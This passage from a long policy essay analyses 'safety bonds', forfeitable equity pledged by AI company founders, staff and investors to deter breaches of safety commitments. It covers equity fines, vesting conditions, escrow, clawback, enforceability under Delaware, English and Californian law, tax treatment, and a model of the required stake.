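Weiss makes this argument about profit caps. It also applies to forfeiture, but it weakens as shareholdings grow. A technology company with 10% of a $1.5 trillion developer owns shares worth $150 billion. It would be very reluctant to lose them, even if it also had a $110 billion contract to supply the developer, because much of that revenue would go on chips, buildings and electricity. The survey covered corporate venture arms in general, and few can have had that much at stake in one company.

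Strategic investors may have little formal control. Their Anthropic shares carry minimal voting rights, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their influence comes more from what they supply. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

The OpenAI Foundation is an unusual shareholder because it formally controls OpenAI. The nonprofit owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. But the foundation's directors would not lose their own money in a forfeiture. The foundation would have less to spend on charitable work, and the loss might weaken the body that is supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission.

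### The company itself and Coffee's equity fine

A company can put equity at stake by promising to issue new shares to an outside recipient if a breach occurs. Existing shareholders keep their shares, but each then owns a smaller fraction of the company.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and a founder owns 10 of them. After a breach, it issues 5 new shares to a charity, bringing the total to 105. The founder's stake falls from 10% to 10/105, or 9.52%, so she has lost 4.8% of what she had, as has every other existing shareholder. Issuing n new shares for every 100 existing shares takes n/(100 + n) of each existing holder's stake. To take 20%, the company has to issue 25 new shares for every 100.

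Coffee proposed something similar in 1981 as a sentence for criminal corporations and called it an "equity fine". The corporation would give a fund for crime victims newly issued shares worth as much as the cash fine needed to deter the crime.

Coffee's main reason was that a large enough cash fine is often impossible. If the authorities catch few offenders, the fine has to be several times the gain, and the company may be unable to pay it. If it can pay, it may lay off workers or close plants, so judges are reluctant to impose the full amount. Coffee cites Standard Chartered, a bank that allegedly gained about $7 billion by hiding transactions with Iranian clients and paid $674 million in penalties. If the chance of catching it was one in four, he calculates, the penalty should have been $28 billion, which would almost certainly have bankrupted it.

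An equity fine can be much larger than a cash fine because a company's market value usually far exceeds its cash, especially if the company is young and growing fast. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) gives the example of a $50 billion company that pays 15% of its value in stock. Anthropic could issue shares worth 10% of its $1.5 trillion valuation, or $150 billion, without spending any of its cash. That is more than the roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it had in June 2026, before its listing.

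Coffee also expected the fine to frighten managers. In 1981 he argued that a hostile takeover would be easier if the victims' fund held a large block of the company's shares. More recently he has argued that the big institutions that now own most large public companies could replace managers who had cost them a fine. Managers at Anthropic would have little to fear from either threat, because Founder LLC keeps 50.1% of the votes however many ordinary shares the company issues. The founders' own stakes would still fall in value.

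The most obvious objection to equity fines is that shareholders who had no part in the crime would pay for it, while some of those who profited may already have sold their shares. Coffee accepts that shareholders would suffer, but cash fines hurt them too, along with workers and creditors. He also anticipates the complaint that equity fines would deprive risky industries of capital, and replies that a cash fine drains more. Another complaint is that they would violate the constitution, and he replies that a state with the power to dissolve a company can impose something milder. A third is that they would amount to creeping nationalisation, and he replies that companies short of cash already settle lawsuits by issuing shares.

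Coffee reports that several countries, including Scotland and Australia, have formally studied the idea and drafted bills, but he doesn't name any that have enacted one. The United States has taken no steps towards it, and he thinks that is unlikely to change.

A bond would avoid much of the legal dispute because the company would agree to the penalty in advance, but it wouldn't remove the unfairness. If Anthropic issued 5 new shares for every 100 existing ones at a $1.5 trillion valuation, existing holders would lose about $71 billion. The seven founders would bear only about $6.7 billion of that, and other shareholders would bear more than 90%. The founders could give themselves nearly the same incentive by pledging $950 million each.

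The company could also restore everyone's ownership percentages by buying back as many shares as it had issued. The penalty would then cost the company cash, as an ordinary fine does. Atkinson's *Corporate Sanctions and Capital Structure* discusses such repurchases as part of a wider study of making companies pay penalties by issuing equity.

*Amoral Drift* describes a similar private arrangement called "flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, which is a loan at a low rate of interest that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's social mission. In Williamson's model, better terms make a hostage worth posting, and here the lender provides those terms. It is hard to find enough investors who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission, especially when a developer needs to raise tens of billions of dollars.

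Anthropic already plans to set aside equity on a similar scale for another purpose. In 2026 it said it would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The commitment doesn't depend on whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, so it isn't a bond. The fund would also be a poor recipient for forfeited shares. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the company would keep control of the shares.

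Several parties can pledge shares to the same bond. Shares from the people who approve releases provide the most direct incentive, and a smaller commitment of new shares from the company would give other shareholders a reason to object to a breach.

| Pledgor | Controls the decision? | Gains from a breach? | Would the loss hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | Yes, if they approve releases | Yes, often by a very large amount | Usually, but less if they have great wealth elsewhere or would have given the shares to the same cause |
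| Employees | As a group, but rarely alone | Yes, if they own shares | Yes, including many who had no part in the breach |
| Venture capital funds | Sometimes, through board seats | Yes | Yes, but most of the loss falls on their backers |
| Strategic investors | Mostly through what they supply | Yes, through contracts as well as shares | Depends on the size of the stake |
| The company | Yes | Yes | All shareholders lose the same proportion, including those with no say |

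## Making shares forfeitable through vesting, escrow and clawback

A bond can make shares forfeitable in three ways, listed from easiest to hardest: attach a safety condition to unvested shares, hold vested shares in escrow, or let someone claw shares back after delivery. Each method applies to different shares, so a bond can use all three on the same person.

The engineer described earlier receives 1,200 of her 4,800 shares on her first anniversary and 100 a month after that. At $50 a share, the whole grant is worth $240,000.

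### A safety condition on unvested shares

An ordinary grant vests if the employee still works for the company on the vesting date. A safety condition adds the requirement that no panel has found a breach by then. The board or its pay committee approves the new term, the company writes it into the grant agreement, and the employee accepts it with the grant. If the condition fails, the company doesn't deliver the shares, so nobody has to hold them in the meantime.

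Companies already grant shares subject to two conditions. In June 2025 Anthropic gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares later. They vest in stages, but Financial Express reports that the registration statement for the company's stock market listing also had to take effect first. A safety condition could be drafted the same way, except that it would depend on something not happening.

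Only the company and the recipient need to agree to a forfeiture condition in a new grant. Existing grants are harder to change because equity plans usually forbid changes that hurt the holder unless she consents. To cover its current staff, a company would have to get their consent or attach the condition to their next grants.

The agreement should also pause vesting when someone files a serious claim, and release the delayed shares to the engineer if the claim fails. Otherwise, another 800 of her shares, worth $40,000, would vest during an eight-month arbitration and could no longer be forfeited.

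The main weakness of this method is that it puts little of founders' equity at risk, because most of their shares vested long ago. All of Amodei's 1,717,000 units were unvested at the end of 2025, but they equaled only 0.7% of the 245 million Class A shares that Financial Express lists for him in September 2026. Unless Anthropic has since granted him far larger awards, a condition on his unvested equity would leave more than 99% of his holding unaffected.

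Vesting works much better for executives who joined recently. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 with an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. If vesting has followed that schedule, about 5 million options, worth roughly $400 million, were still unvested when Anthropic listed at $83 a share.

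Faster vesting leaves fewer shares that this method can make forfeitable. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) links OpenAI's removal of its minimum vesting period to competition for staff. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker (2025) thought it unlikely that start-ups in general would follow.

Removing the one-year wait would weaken a bond only during the first year. After 11 months, the engineer would own 1,100 shares instead of none. On her first anniversary she would own 1,200 under either schedule, and the schedules would be identical from then on. Shortening the total vesting period would weaken the bond more. If her grant vested evenly over two years, only 2,400 shares would be unvested after the first year, compared with 3,600 now.

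### Vested shares in escrow

Vested shares belong to the pledgor, so she has to hand them over before anything goes wrong. The usual steps would be:

1. The pledgor and the company agree on the number of shares, the commitment and the length of the bond.
2. The company and anyone else with rights over the shares consent in writing.
3. The pledgor, the company, the escrow agent and the future recipient sign an escrow agreement. It names the document the agent must act on, such as a signed decision by the panel.
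4. The pledgor signs a transfer form in advance, so that the agent won't need her cooperation after a breach.
5. The firm that keeps the company's share register moves the shares into the agent's name.
6. When the bond expires, the agent returns the shares unless a claim is still pending.

Nobody at OpenAI could do this without the company's written consent. An employee couldn't avoid this requirement by keeping her shares and promising to deliver them after a breach, because OpenAI also treats forward contracts and other indirect interests as violations and warns that they may invalidate the underlying equity. The company therefore has to be a party to the bond. The same policy also helps a bond by making it harder for a pledgor to sell her interest in the shares privately.

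Trustees, spouses and lenders may also have to sign the agreement. After the listing, Amodei reported holding 202.8 million shares and stock units directly and 35.9 million through trusts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. If he signed only for himself, the agreement could fail to cover the 15% held in trusts. In California, shares earned during a marriage usually belong to both spouses, so the other spouse should consent. A bank that has lent money against the shares would have to give up its claim, or it might take them before the charity could.

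Escrow most obviously fails if the pledgor and the company can change the agreement by themselves, because they could release the shares the day before they break the commitment. The recipient or some other outsider therefore needs a veto over changes.

If the founder and the charity both demand the shares, an escrow agent with unclear instructions will probably hold on to them and ask a court what to do, which could take years. The agreement should therefore tell the agent to obey the panel's decision and ignore everyone else.

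The shares may also leave escrow too early. If a company skips a test in the last month of a five-year bond and an employee reveals it three months later, the founder will already have her shares back. A bond could cover five years of conduct but hold the shares for seven. It should also apply to whatever replaces the shares, because a takeover might turn them into cash or shares in the buyer.

### Precedents for putting founders' shares in escrow

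American state regulators have long been suspicious of promotional shares, which insiders bought cheaply before the company sold stock to the public. The North American Securities Administrators Association, whose members include these regulators, publishes a model policy under which insiders lock up their promotional shares or place them in escrow. The model lock-in lasts two years and releases small amounts during the second year. If the company is liquidated during the lock-in, public investors get back what they paid before the insiders share in the rest.

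These rules delay or subordinate insiders' claims, but they don't punish misconduct. They also wouldn't normally apply to a large AI developer, because a 1996 federal law stops states from imposing such requirements on companies that list on a major exchange.

Regulators in British Columbia and some other Canadian provinces made founders earn their shares back through performance escrow. An agent held the shares and released them as the company produced cash flow or, for a mining company, spent money on exploration. Shares that hadn't qualified for release by a deadline were cancelled. In 2002 a national policy moved new listings to a fixed schedule, which releases shares over 18 months for established companies and 36 months for newer ones. The policy exempts companies worth at least C$100 million.

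The most useful precedent is the blank-cheque company, which raises money on the stock market and then looks for a business to buy. The sponsor who sets up the company typically pays $25,000 for founder shares that make up 20% of it. The merger agreement with the business it buys often makes some of those shares forfeitable. For example, the sponsor might lose a third of them unless the share price stays above $12.50 for 20 out of 30 trading days within five years.

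Sponsors do forfeit valuable founder shares under these agreements, usually without a lawsuit. But the forfeiture depends on a share price, which anyone can look up, whereas finding out whether a company tested a model properly requires an investigation. Sponsors also accept the condition to get a merger done, and a founder who volunteers a safety bond may have no similar reward.

A company can also write forfeiture into its charter, the document that defines its classes of shares. Anthropic has done this for control rights. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. After the transition, the company redeems the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares for nothing.

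A founder could similarly exchange some ordinary shares for a new class that the company must redeem for nothing after a breach. The condition would still apply if she gave the shares to a trust. However, creating the class may require a shareholder vote, and shareholders can vote to change a charter. Anthropic's founders control most of those votes, so the new class would need its own protection against amendment.

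### Clawback after delivery

A clawback starts with a clause in the grant agreement. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, a dispute between a car-parts company and a former plant manager, the clause covered the stock units, the shares they turned into and the proceeds of any sale. Rutledge had to give them up if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving.

After a breach, the company or another party named in the agreement demands the shares or the money. If the holder refuses, whoever made the demand has to sue or go to arbitration.

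Recovering stock benefits in court can take a long time even when the facts are simple. Rutledge resigned in April 2021 and soon joined a competitor. The Delaware Supreme Court decided *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024) in December 2024, and it only answered questions of law for the federal court hearing the case. Seitz also discusses a suit that the insurance company W. R. Berkley brought in 2019 against a former vice president, Dunai, over more than $200,000 in stock benefits. The company won the appeal in February 2024. A safety bond would add a dispute over whether the AI company had broken its commitment.

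The clause must also say how to value shares the holder has sold. LKQ's agreement required holders to repay the sale proceeds. If the engineer sold 1,000 shares at $50 and the price later reached $200, she would owe $50,000, while a colleague who had kept the same number would lose shares worth $200,000. A proceeds clause gives people who expect the price to rise no reason to sell early, but those who happen to sell before a large increase owe less.

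American law already requires listed companies to claw back some executive pay when they have to correct a material error in their accounts. The requirement comes from Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in 2022 and which Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange apply to the companies they list. It covers pay that executive officers received in the three financial years before the correction became necessary, if that pay depended on a financial measure such as revenue, profit or the share price.

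Suppose an executive received 10,000 shares because reported revenue had reached a target, and the corrected figure would have earned her only 6,000. The company must recover the other 4,000, even if she had nothing to do with the error.

Anthropic came under this rule when it listed, but the rule wouldn't help after a safety breach, because a company can skip a test and still publish accurate accounts. The rule also excludes shares that vest with time alone, and would exclude shares that vest on a safety condition. But a bond could usefully copy its ban on reimbursement, which prevents the company from compensating an executive for what she has to return or paying for insurance against the loss. Without a similar term, a company could let the panel take an executive's shares and then pay her back.

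### What remains within reach of one grant

Suppose the engineer's agreement uses all three methods. Her unvested shares are subject to a safety condition. Half of each vesting batch goes into escrow for two years, and the other half goes straight to her. Any shares delivered to her are subject to clawback for three years. Ignoring tax, her 4,800 shares would move as follows.

| End of year | Unvested | In escrow | Subject only to clawback | Out of reach |
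|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 4,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 5 | 0 | 600 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

After two years, the company or the escrow agent can still stop 3,600 shares from reaching her. That number falls to 1,200 after four years and zero after six. Much of the amount in the clawback column may be hard to recover, because she may have sold the shares and spent the money on a house.

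The risk from an AI company's models is unlikely to shrink on the same timetable. New grants each year would keep the forfeitable stake from shrinking, as long as they carry the same conditions. A founder who gets few new grants would need a longer escrow.

### How shares escape through tender offers and listings

Before a company goes public, employees mainly turn shares into cash through tender offers and company buybacks. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. On the engineer's schedule, someone with exactly two years' service could sell 480 of her 2,400 vested shares. A cap like this leaves most of the stake in place, but in sales as large as the OpenAI ones described earlier, employees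 could sell much of their stake in one day. An escrow agreement should bar pledged shares from these sales.

A stock market listing gives shareholders more opportunity to sell. Companies usually slow the selling with a lock-up, which is a promise not to sell for a while. A lock-up doesn't make shares forfeitable, because the holder gets full use of her shares when it ends, whether or not the company has behaved well.

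Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading in November 2026. Mint reports that they can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, expected in early 2027. An employee who held 3,000 vested shares at the listing could therefore sell 1,350 within a few months.

After that, most employees must sell through a 10b5-1 plan under American securities rules, in which the seller fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Anthropic makes many of them wait 60 days between setting up a plan and selling, to prevent insider trading. For a bond, the wait also gives a little warning before shares are sold, but 60 days is probably too short to investigate a breach. A plan that an employee set up before the breach could also keep selling her shares while the panel met, unless the bond suspended it.

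The founders have to wait longer. According to Financial Express, they can transfer up to 29% of the shares under their lock-up after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if that comes sooner. They can transfer the rest after the third-quarter results or on day 365. For Amodei, 29% of the holding he reported after the listing would be about 69 million shares, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price.

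This leaves about a year in which the founders can't transfer most of their shares. It would be a convenient time to negotiate a bond, with the shares going into escrow on the day the lock-up releases them. Lock-up agreements commonly forbid pledges as well as sales, so putting the shares into escrow earlier would probably require the underwriters' permission.

### Whether a court would enforce the forfeiture

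Delaware law matters most because so many American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Two recent decisions by the state's Supreme Court make forfeiture easier to enforce, although both concerned people who left to compete with their former firms.

In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, the partnership agreement allowed the financial firm to withhold payments from departing partners who competed with it. A lower court tested the clause for reasonableness, as it would a ban on competing, and struck it down. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed in January 2024 (Proskauer, 2024). The partners remained free to compete, but they had agreed to receive the money only if they did not.

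In December 2024, *LKQ* extended this reasoning from partnerships to ordinary stock agreements. Rutledge earned $109,000 a year and was not a financier, and LKQ sought eight years of share proceeds from him. In *LKQ Corporation v. Rutledge* (2024), the Seventh Circuit had doubted whether the Cantor rule applied to less sophisticated people and to such a wide forfeiture. Seitz answered that the rule was not limited to partnerships and applied even though Rutledge had already received the benefits. But he left open whether a court should review a clawback for reasonableness if it is so long and financially severe that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice.

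Both decisions rest partly on the employee choice doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts enforce a forfeiture because the employee could work out what she would lose by joining a competitor before choosing to do so. Debevoise (2024) describes the ruling as covering an employee who leaves voluntarily and competes. An engineer who loses shares because her employer skipped a safety test has made no such choice.

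Other parts of the reasoning apply better to a safety bond. Delaware courts respect agreements that people enter freely. A safety condition doesn't discourage anyone from changing jobs, so courts would lack the main reason for reviewing such clauses strictly. None of the decisions involved someone who lost shares because of the company's conduct, so the precedents are strongest for a chief executive who approves the release herself, weaker for an executive who could have objected, and weakest for an engineer in another department.

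A court might refuse to enforce a founder's bond because it is a penalty. American courts generally use that term for a payment for breach of contract that is far larger than any loss the parties could reasonably have expected, and they won't enforce one. A founder who forfeits $500 million over a skipped test that harmed nobody could argue that the forfeiture is a penalty, especially since the bond's main purpose is to deter.

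Cantor Fitzgerald avoided this rule because the court treated the forfeiture as a condition for receiving money, not as damages for a breach. A bond should copy that structure. The founder should transfer the shares at the start, under an agreement that she gets them back if no panel finds a breach by a certain date, rather than agree to pay $500 million if the company breaks its promise.

This might not be enough, because the Delaware cases concerned extra benefits that an employer had offered on certain terms, while a founder would be pledging shares she already owned. A judge could decide that the escrow is really a penalty. The bond would look more like an ordinary bargain if the founder received something in return, such as a matching pledge from a rival. Explaining in the agreement why the harm from a breach is hard to price would also help.

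English courts may be more willing to enforce a bond. In *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), the founder of an advertising group sold a majority stake and promised not to compete. When he broke the promise, he lost later payments and had to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The UK Supreme Court upheld both terms because the buyer had a legitimate interest in his loyalty that went beyond recovering its provable losses. The public has a strong interest in safety tests, but it wouldn't be a party to the contract, so the bond would have to name someone who could assert that interest.

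OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California adds rules to protect employees' wages. An employer must promptly pay all earned wages when an employee leaves. It can't take back wages it has already paid, and employees can't sign these rights away. California also limits an employer's power to avoid its laws by choosing another state's law in a contract, unless the employee had her own lawyer in the negotiations.

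The leading case on unvested stock is the Supreme Court of California's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company shares at a 25% discount. He would forfeit them if he resigned within two years. He resigned in March 1996, lost 82 shares and sued for the pay he had used to buy them. The court agreed that the shares were a form of wages but held that he hadn't earned full ownership, because he hadn't stayed for two years.

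This supports putting conditions on unvested shares. But the court stressed that Schachter's own actions, "not the company's", had caused the loss. If Citigroup had dismissed him without cause, the plan would have refunded the pay he had put in. The court connected that refund to a general rule of contract law that one party may not stop the other from completing its side of the contract.

An engineer who had done all her work could use the same principle against a safety condition, arguing that the company prevented her shares from vesting by skipping the test. Her argument would be stronger if the forfeited shares went back to the company, because the company would then profit from its own breach.

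The company could reasonably answer that in *Prachasaisoradej v. Ralphs Grocery* (2007), the same court allowed a supermarket chain to base bonuses on store profits, which no single worker controls. A company might similarly offer shares that vest only if it keeps its safety commitments. It should offer them on top of normal pay, state the condition before the work begins and give any forfeited shares to an outsider.

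Clawing back vested shares from Californian employees looks much riskier, because those shares are wages the company has already paid. Founders' original shares are safer to use. Founders typically buy them for very little when they set up the company, so the shares are an investment rather than wages. A voluntary escrow of those shares, which the founder negotiates with her own lawyer's help, is the form of bond most likely to be enforceable.

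### Tax on shares that the holder may lose

Under Section 83 of the American tax code, someone who receives shares for work pays income tax on them when she can transfer them or when they no longer face a "substantial risk of forfeiture", whichever comes first. The tax depends on their value at that time. With restricted stock units, she usually pays when the company delivers the shares.

A safety condition may not postpone the tax. Under the Treasury's regulations, a condition other than continued work postpones it only if the condition relates to the purpose of the grant and there is a substantial possibility that the holder will lose the shares. The risk of dismissal for misconduct, for example, doesn't count. A company that says it will almost certainly keep its safety commitments would find it awkward to tell the tax authorities that forfeiture is a substantial possibility.

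The engineer could therefore owe tax on shares that she can't sell. When her first 1,200 shares vest at $50, she has $60,000 of taxable income. If her combined tax rate is 40%, she owes $24,000 and has to sell 480 shares to pay it. Another 600 go into escrow, which leaves her with 120. If more than 60% of each batch went into escrow, she would have to find some of the tax money elsewhere.

If she later forfeits the 600 escrowed shares, she will have paid $12,000 in tax on them. The regulations treat the loss as an ordinary loss up to the amount on which she paid tax, which is better for her than a capital loss. But limits on employees' deductions may make the loss hard to deduct. Repaying money under a clawback raises similar difficulties, because she had a full right to the money when she received it and lost that right only later.

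People who receive restricted shares can also choose, within 30 days, to be taxed at the start under section 83(b). This is attractive in a new company. If the shares are worth $1 each, the engineer pays tax on only $4,800, and later growth isn't taxed as salary. If she then forfeits the shares, she can't deduct the income she was taxed on. That hardly matters at $1 a share, but at $50 she would have paid $96,000 in tax on shares she might never get to keep.

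A company could protect blameless employees by promising them cash for any shares they forfeit, but this could jeopardize any tax deferral on those shares. In Schachter's case, the Supreme Court of California observed that paying employees who resigned or were dismissed for cause would probably have endangered the deferral, because they would no longer have faced a real risk of loss.

Founders face fewer tax problems. The Internal Revenue Service ruled in 2007 that adding restrictions to vested shares doesn't trigger new tax under section 83, so a founder can generally put her shares in escrow without owing tax. If she forfeits them, she has little to deduct because she paid almost nothing for them.

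Forfeiting shares would cost a founder less than their market value, because she would have owed tax if she had sold them. A Californian founder who sold $500 million of shares would pay about 37% in federal and state taxes and keep roughly $315 million. If the forfeited shares went to a charity, she might also try to claim a charitable deduction. It isn't clear that a forced transfer would qualify, but the agreement should require her to give up any deduction so that other taxpayers don't bear part of the penalty.

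## Working out how large the stake must be

The stake in a bond usually has to be several times what the pledgor would gain from a breach, because a breach has a good chance of going undetected.

### The size of a cash bond

The standard analysis goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which considered making law enforcers post bonds so that they wouldn't take bribes. Suppose an inspector can take a bribe of $10,000 and has a one-in-five chance of losing her bond if she does. A $50,000 bond makes her expected loss $10,000, just enough to cancel the gain. In general, if cheating is worth v and the chance of detection is p, the bond has to be at least v/p. Ritter and Taylor (1997), in *Economic Models of Employee Motivation*, conclude that the punishment for anything hard to detect has to be out of proportion to the offence.

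Cheating is often a continuing temptation rather than a single decision. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) models a worker who can slack off at any moment. Over a shorter period he gains less, but his employer is also less likely to catch him, so the ratio of his gain to his chance of being caught, v/p, stays the same. If rushing the safety work makes a founder $20 million richer each week, with a 1% chance each week that she loses her pledged shares, she needs to have $2 billion at stake the whole time to deter her, a hundred times her weekly gain.

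Akerlof and Katz also showed that deferred pay is an imperfect substitute for a bond posted at the start, because it takes time to build up. If an executive needs $40 million at stake and her forfeitable pay grows by $10 million a year, it won't deter her for the first four years. Founders can avoid this delay because they already own shares to pledge. Another idea in the same paper is to put recent recruits in jobs that are easy to monitor and move them up once they have more to lose. A company could adapt this for newer executives, perhaps by letting them approve releases only after their forfeitable stakes have reached the required size.

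### The condition for shares

When the bond consists of shares, the gain from a breach and the stake both depend on the company's value. Suppose the pledgor owns a fraction a of a company worth V, and a breach would raise that value by G. With probability p, someone detects the breach and she loses a fraction f of her whole holding.

If she complies, her shares are worth aV. If she commits the breach, they are worth a(V + G) when nobody finds out and a(V + G)(1 − f) when somebody does. On average she ends up with a(V + G)(1 − pf). Complying is at least as good for her when

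aV ≥ a(V + G)(1 − pf).

Dividing both sides by a(V + G) and rearranging gives the condition for compliance:

p × f ≥ G/(V + G).

Her ownership share, a, cancels out. Someone with 2% of the company gains ten times as much from the breach as someone with 0.2%, but she also loses ten times as much when she forfeits the same fraction of her holding. A founder's large holding is therefore no reason to expect her to be more careful. The fraction at risk has to grow with the gain from a breach, however many shares she has.

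### A hypothetical founder with 2%

Suppose a founder owns 2% of a $1 trillion company, a stake worth $20 billion. Skipping a safety test would raise the company's value by 10%, and there is a 25% chance that she would then forfeit shares. G/(V + G) is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, and dividing by 0.25 gives a required fraction of about 36%. In dollars, skipping the test would make her $2 billion richer, so she must stand to lose $8 billion of a holding that would then be worth $22 billion.

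Few founders could post that much in cash. Each of Anthropic's founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the company's listing, according to Financial Express. At $83 a share, each founder raised about $280 million before tax.

The table shows the fraction of her holding that a pledgor must stand to lose for other gains and other chances of detection.

| Gain from the breach, as a share of the company's value | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
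|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 48% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 91% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 25% | Impossible | 80% | 40% | 22% |
| 50% | Impossible | Impossible | 67% | 37% |

If the breach were worth 50% of the company's current value, the hypothetical founder would gain $10 billion and would have to stand to lose $40 billion to be deterred. Her whole holding would be worth only $30 billion, so no stake would be enough. Even a founder who pledges her whole holding has a financial reason to commit any breach worth more than p/(1 − p) of the company's current value, or one third when p is 25%.

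This ceiling is the main difference from the textbook bond. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) shows that in the simplest economic model of employee crime, a firm should spend nothing on monitoring and rely on large bonds instead. But a founder can't lose more than all her shares, so beyond a certain point only better detection helps. Raising p from 25% to 50% lifts the ceiling from a third of the company's value to all of it.

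The gain from breaking a commitment will often be hard to estimate, but it clearly varies a lot between commitments. Suppose a safety test delays by six weeks a product that would earn $2 billion a month. Skipping the test is worth $3 billion, or 0.3% of a $1 trillion company, so at a 25% chance of detection the founder needs to risk only 1.2% of her holding. Halting the training of a model that would put the company far ahead of its rivals could easily cost 10% of the company's value or more. The founder in the first example, who pledged a quarter of her shares, would have enough at stake for the first commitment but not the second.

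A bond that covers both kinds of commitment should require forfeiting more shares for the more profitable breach. If the penalty is the same for every breach, the bond gives someone who has already committed a small one no further reason to avoid a large one. Dickens and colleagues suggest that workers forfeit a larger fraction of a bond for more serious misconduct.

### When discovery also lowers the share price

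A founder may also lose money because investors sell when they learn of the breach. Suppose the share price falls by 30%. Her $22 billion holding drops to $15.4 billion, a loss of $6.6 billion before she forfeits anything. To bring the total to $8 billion she has to forfeit only another $1.4 billion, or about 9% of her shares. If d is the proportional fall in the price, the condition becomes

p × [1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)] ≥ G/(V + G).

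Setting the stake at 9% on this basis would be risky, because investors may not care much about a skipped test. If the news only wiped out the 10% gain, the founder would still need to have 30% of her shares at risk.

She might also sell before anyone finds out. If she had pledged 9% and sold the rest at the higher price, discovery would cost her at most the pledged shares, worth $2 billion. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, her expected loss would be $500 million, against a gain of $2 billion. Pledging 36% would avoid this problem, because the expected loss from the pledged shares alone would be enough to offset the gain.

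### Relaxing the assumptions

The basic condition assumes that the founder cares only about her average wealth, that complying costs the company nothing, and that nobody takes her shares by mistake.

A smaller stake will deter people who dislike risk, as most do. Suppose all the founder's wealth is in the company and each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, a common assumption in economics. The condition is then (1 − f)^p ≤ V/(V + G), and the required fraction falls from 36% to 32%. It also becomes possible to deter a breach worth 50%, with a stake of 80%. But people who start companies and keep most of their wealth in them may mind risk less than most people do, so the larger figures are safer.

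An extra billion matters little to a founder who already has twenty, so both the financial temptation and the bond influence her less. The bond may therefore still offset the financial gain, but she will care less about money relative to the other things she wants.

She may, for example, want to make a discovery first or believe that her model will cure diseases. If such motives for the breach are worth $1 billion to her, her total gain is $3 billion, and she must stand to lose $12 billion, or 55% of her holding. If they are worth more than $3.5 billion, even forfeiting her whole holding wouldn't be enough to deter her. Other motives can favour compliance. If she would give up $1 billion rather than break a promise, a stake of 18% of her holding is enough.

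Anthropic warns in its listing document that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, The Straits Times reports. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence about what the founders want. We also can't infer from it which way they would lean if a safety test delayed a model they thought the world needed.

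When these motives are included, the size of the holding matters again. A reluctance worth $1 billion will stop a founder with 0.2% of the company, who would gain $200 million from the breach, but not one with 2%, who would gain $2 billion. A larger holding can therefore make a conscientious founder less careful. It has the opposite effect on a founder whose other motives favour the breach, because forfeiture costs her more relative to those motives. If she owned 4% instead of 2%, the required fraction in the $1 billion example would fall from 55% to 45%.

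The belief that a rival will win otherwise may be the hardest motive to offset. Models of competition between AI developers show strong pressure to deploy systems before they are safe, according to Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Suppose the founder sees a one-in-five chance that running the test will let a rival take half her company's value. Complying then has an expected cost, L, equal to 10% of V, and the condition becomes

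p × f ≥ (G + L)/(V + G).

The required fraction doubles to 73%. If she puts the chance at two in five, no stake is large enough.

Getting the rival to make a matching pledge would probably help more than raising the stake. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can promise each other to act safely. The promise takes effect only if all of them agree, and some punish anyone who breaks it. A bond could likewise take effect only once the rival's founders have posted a comparable one.

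Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Under the Windfall Clause that Bova and colleagues study, developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. In their model, joining benefits firms in a wide range of scenarios, and firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous. If such donations halved what the breach was worth to shareholders, the hypothetical founder would need to risk 19% of her holding rather than 36%. Real companies might not join as readily as those in the model.

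Mistakes raise the required stake, because complying no longer guarantees that she keeps her shares. If q is the chance that an innocent founder loses them, the condition becomes

f ≥ G/[p(V + G) − qV].

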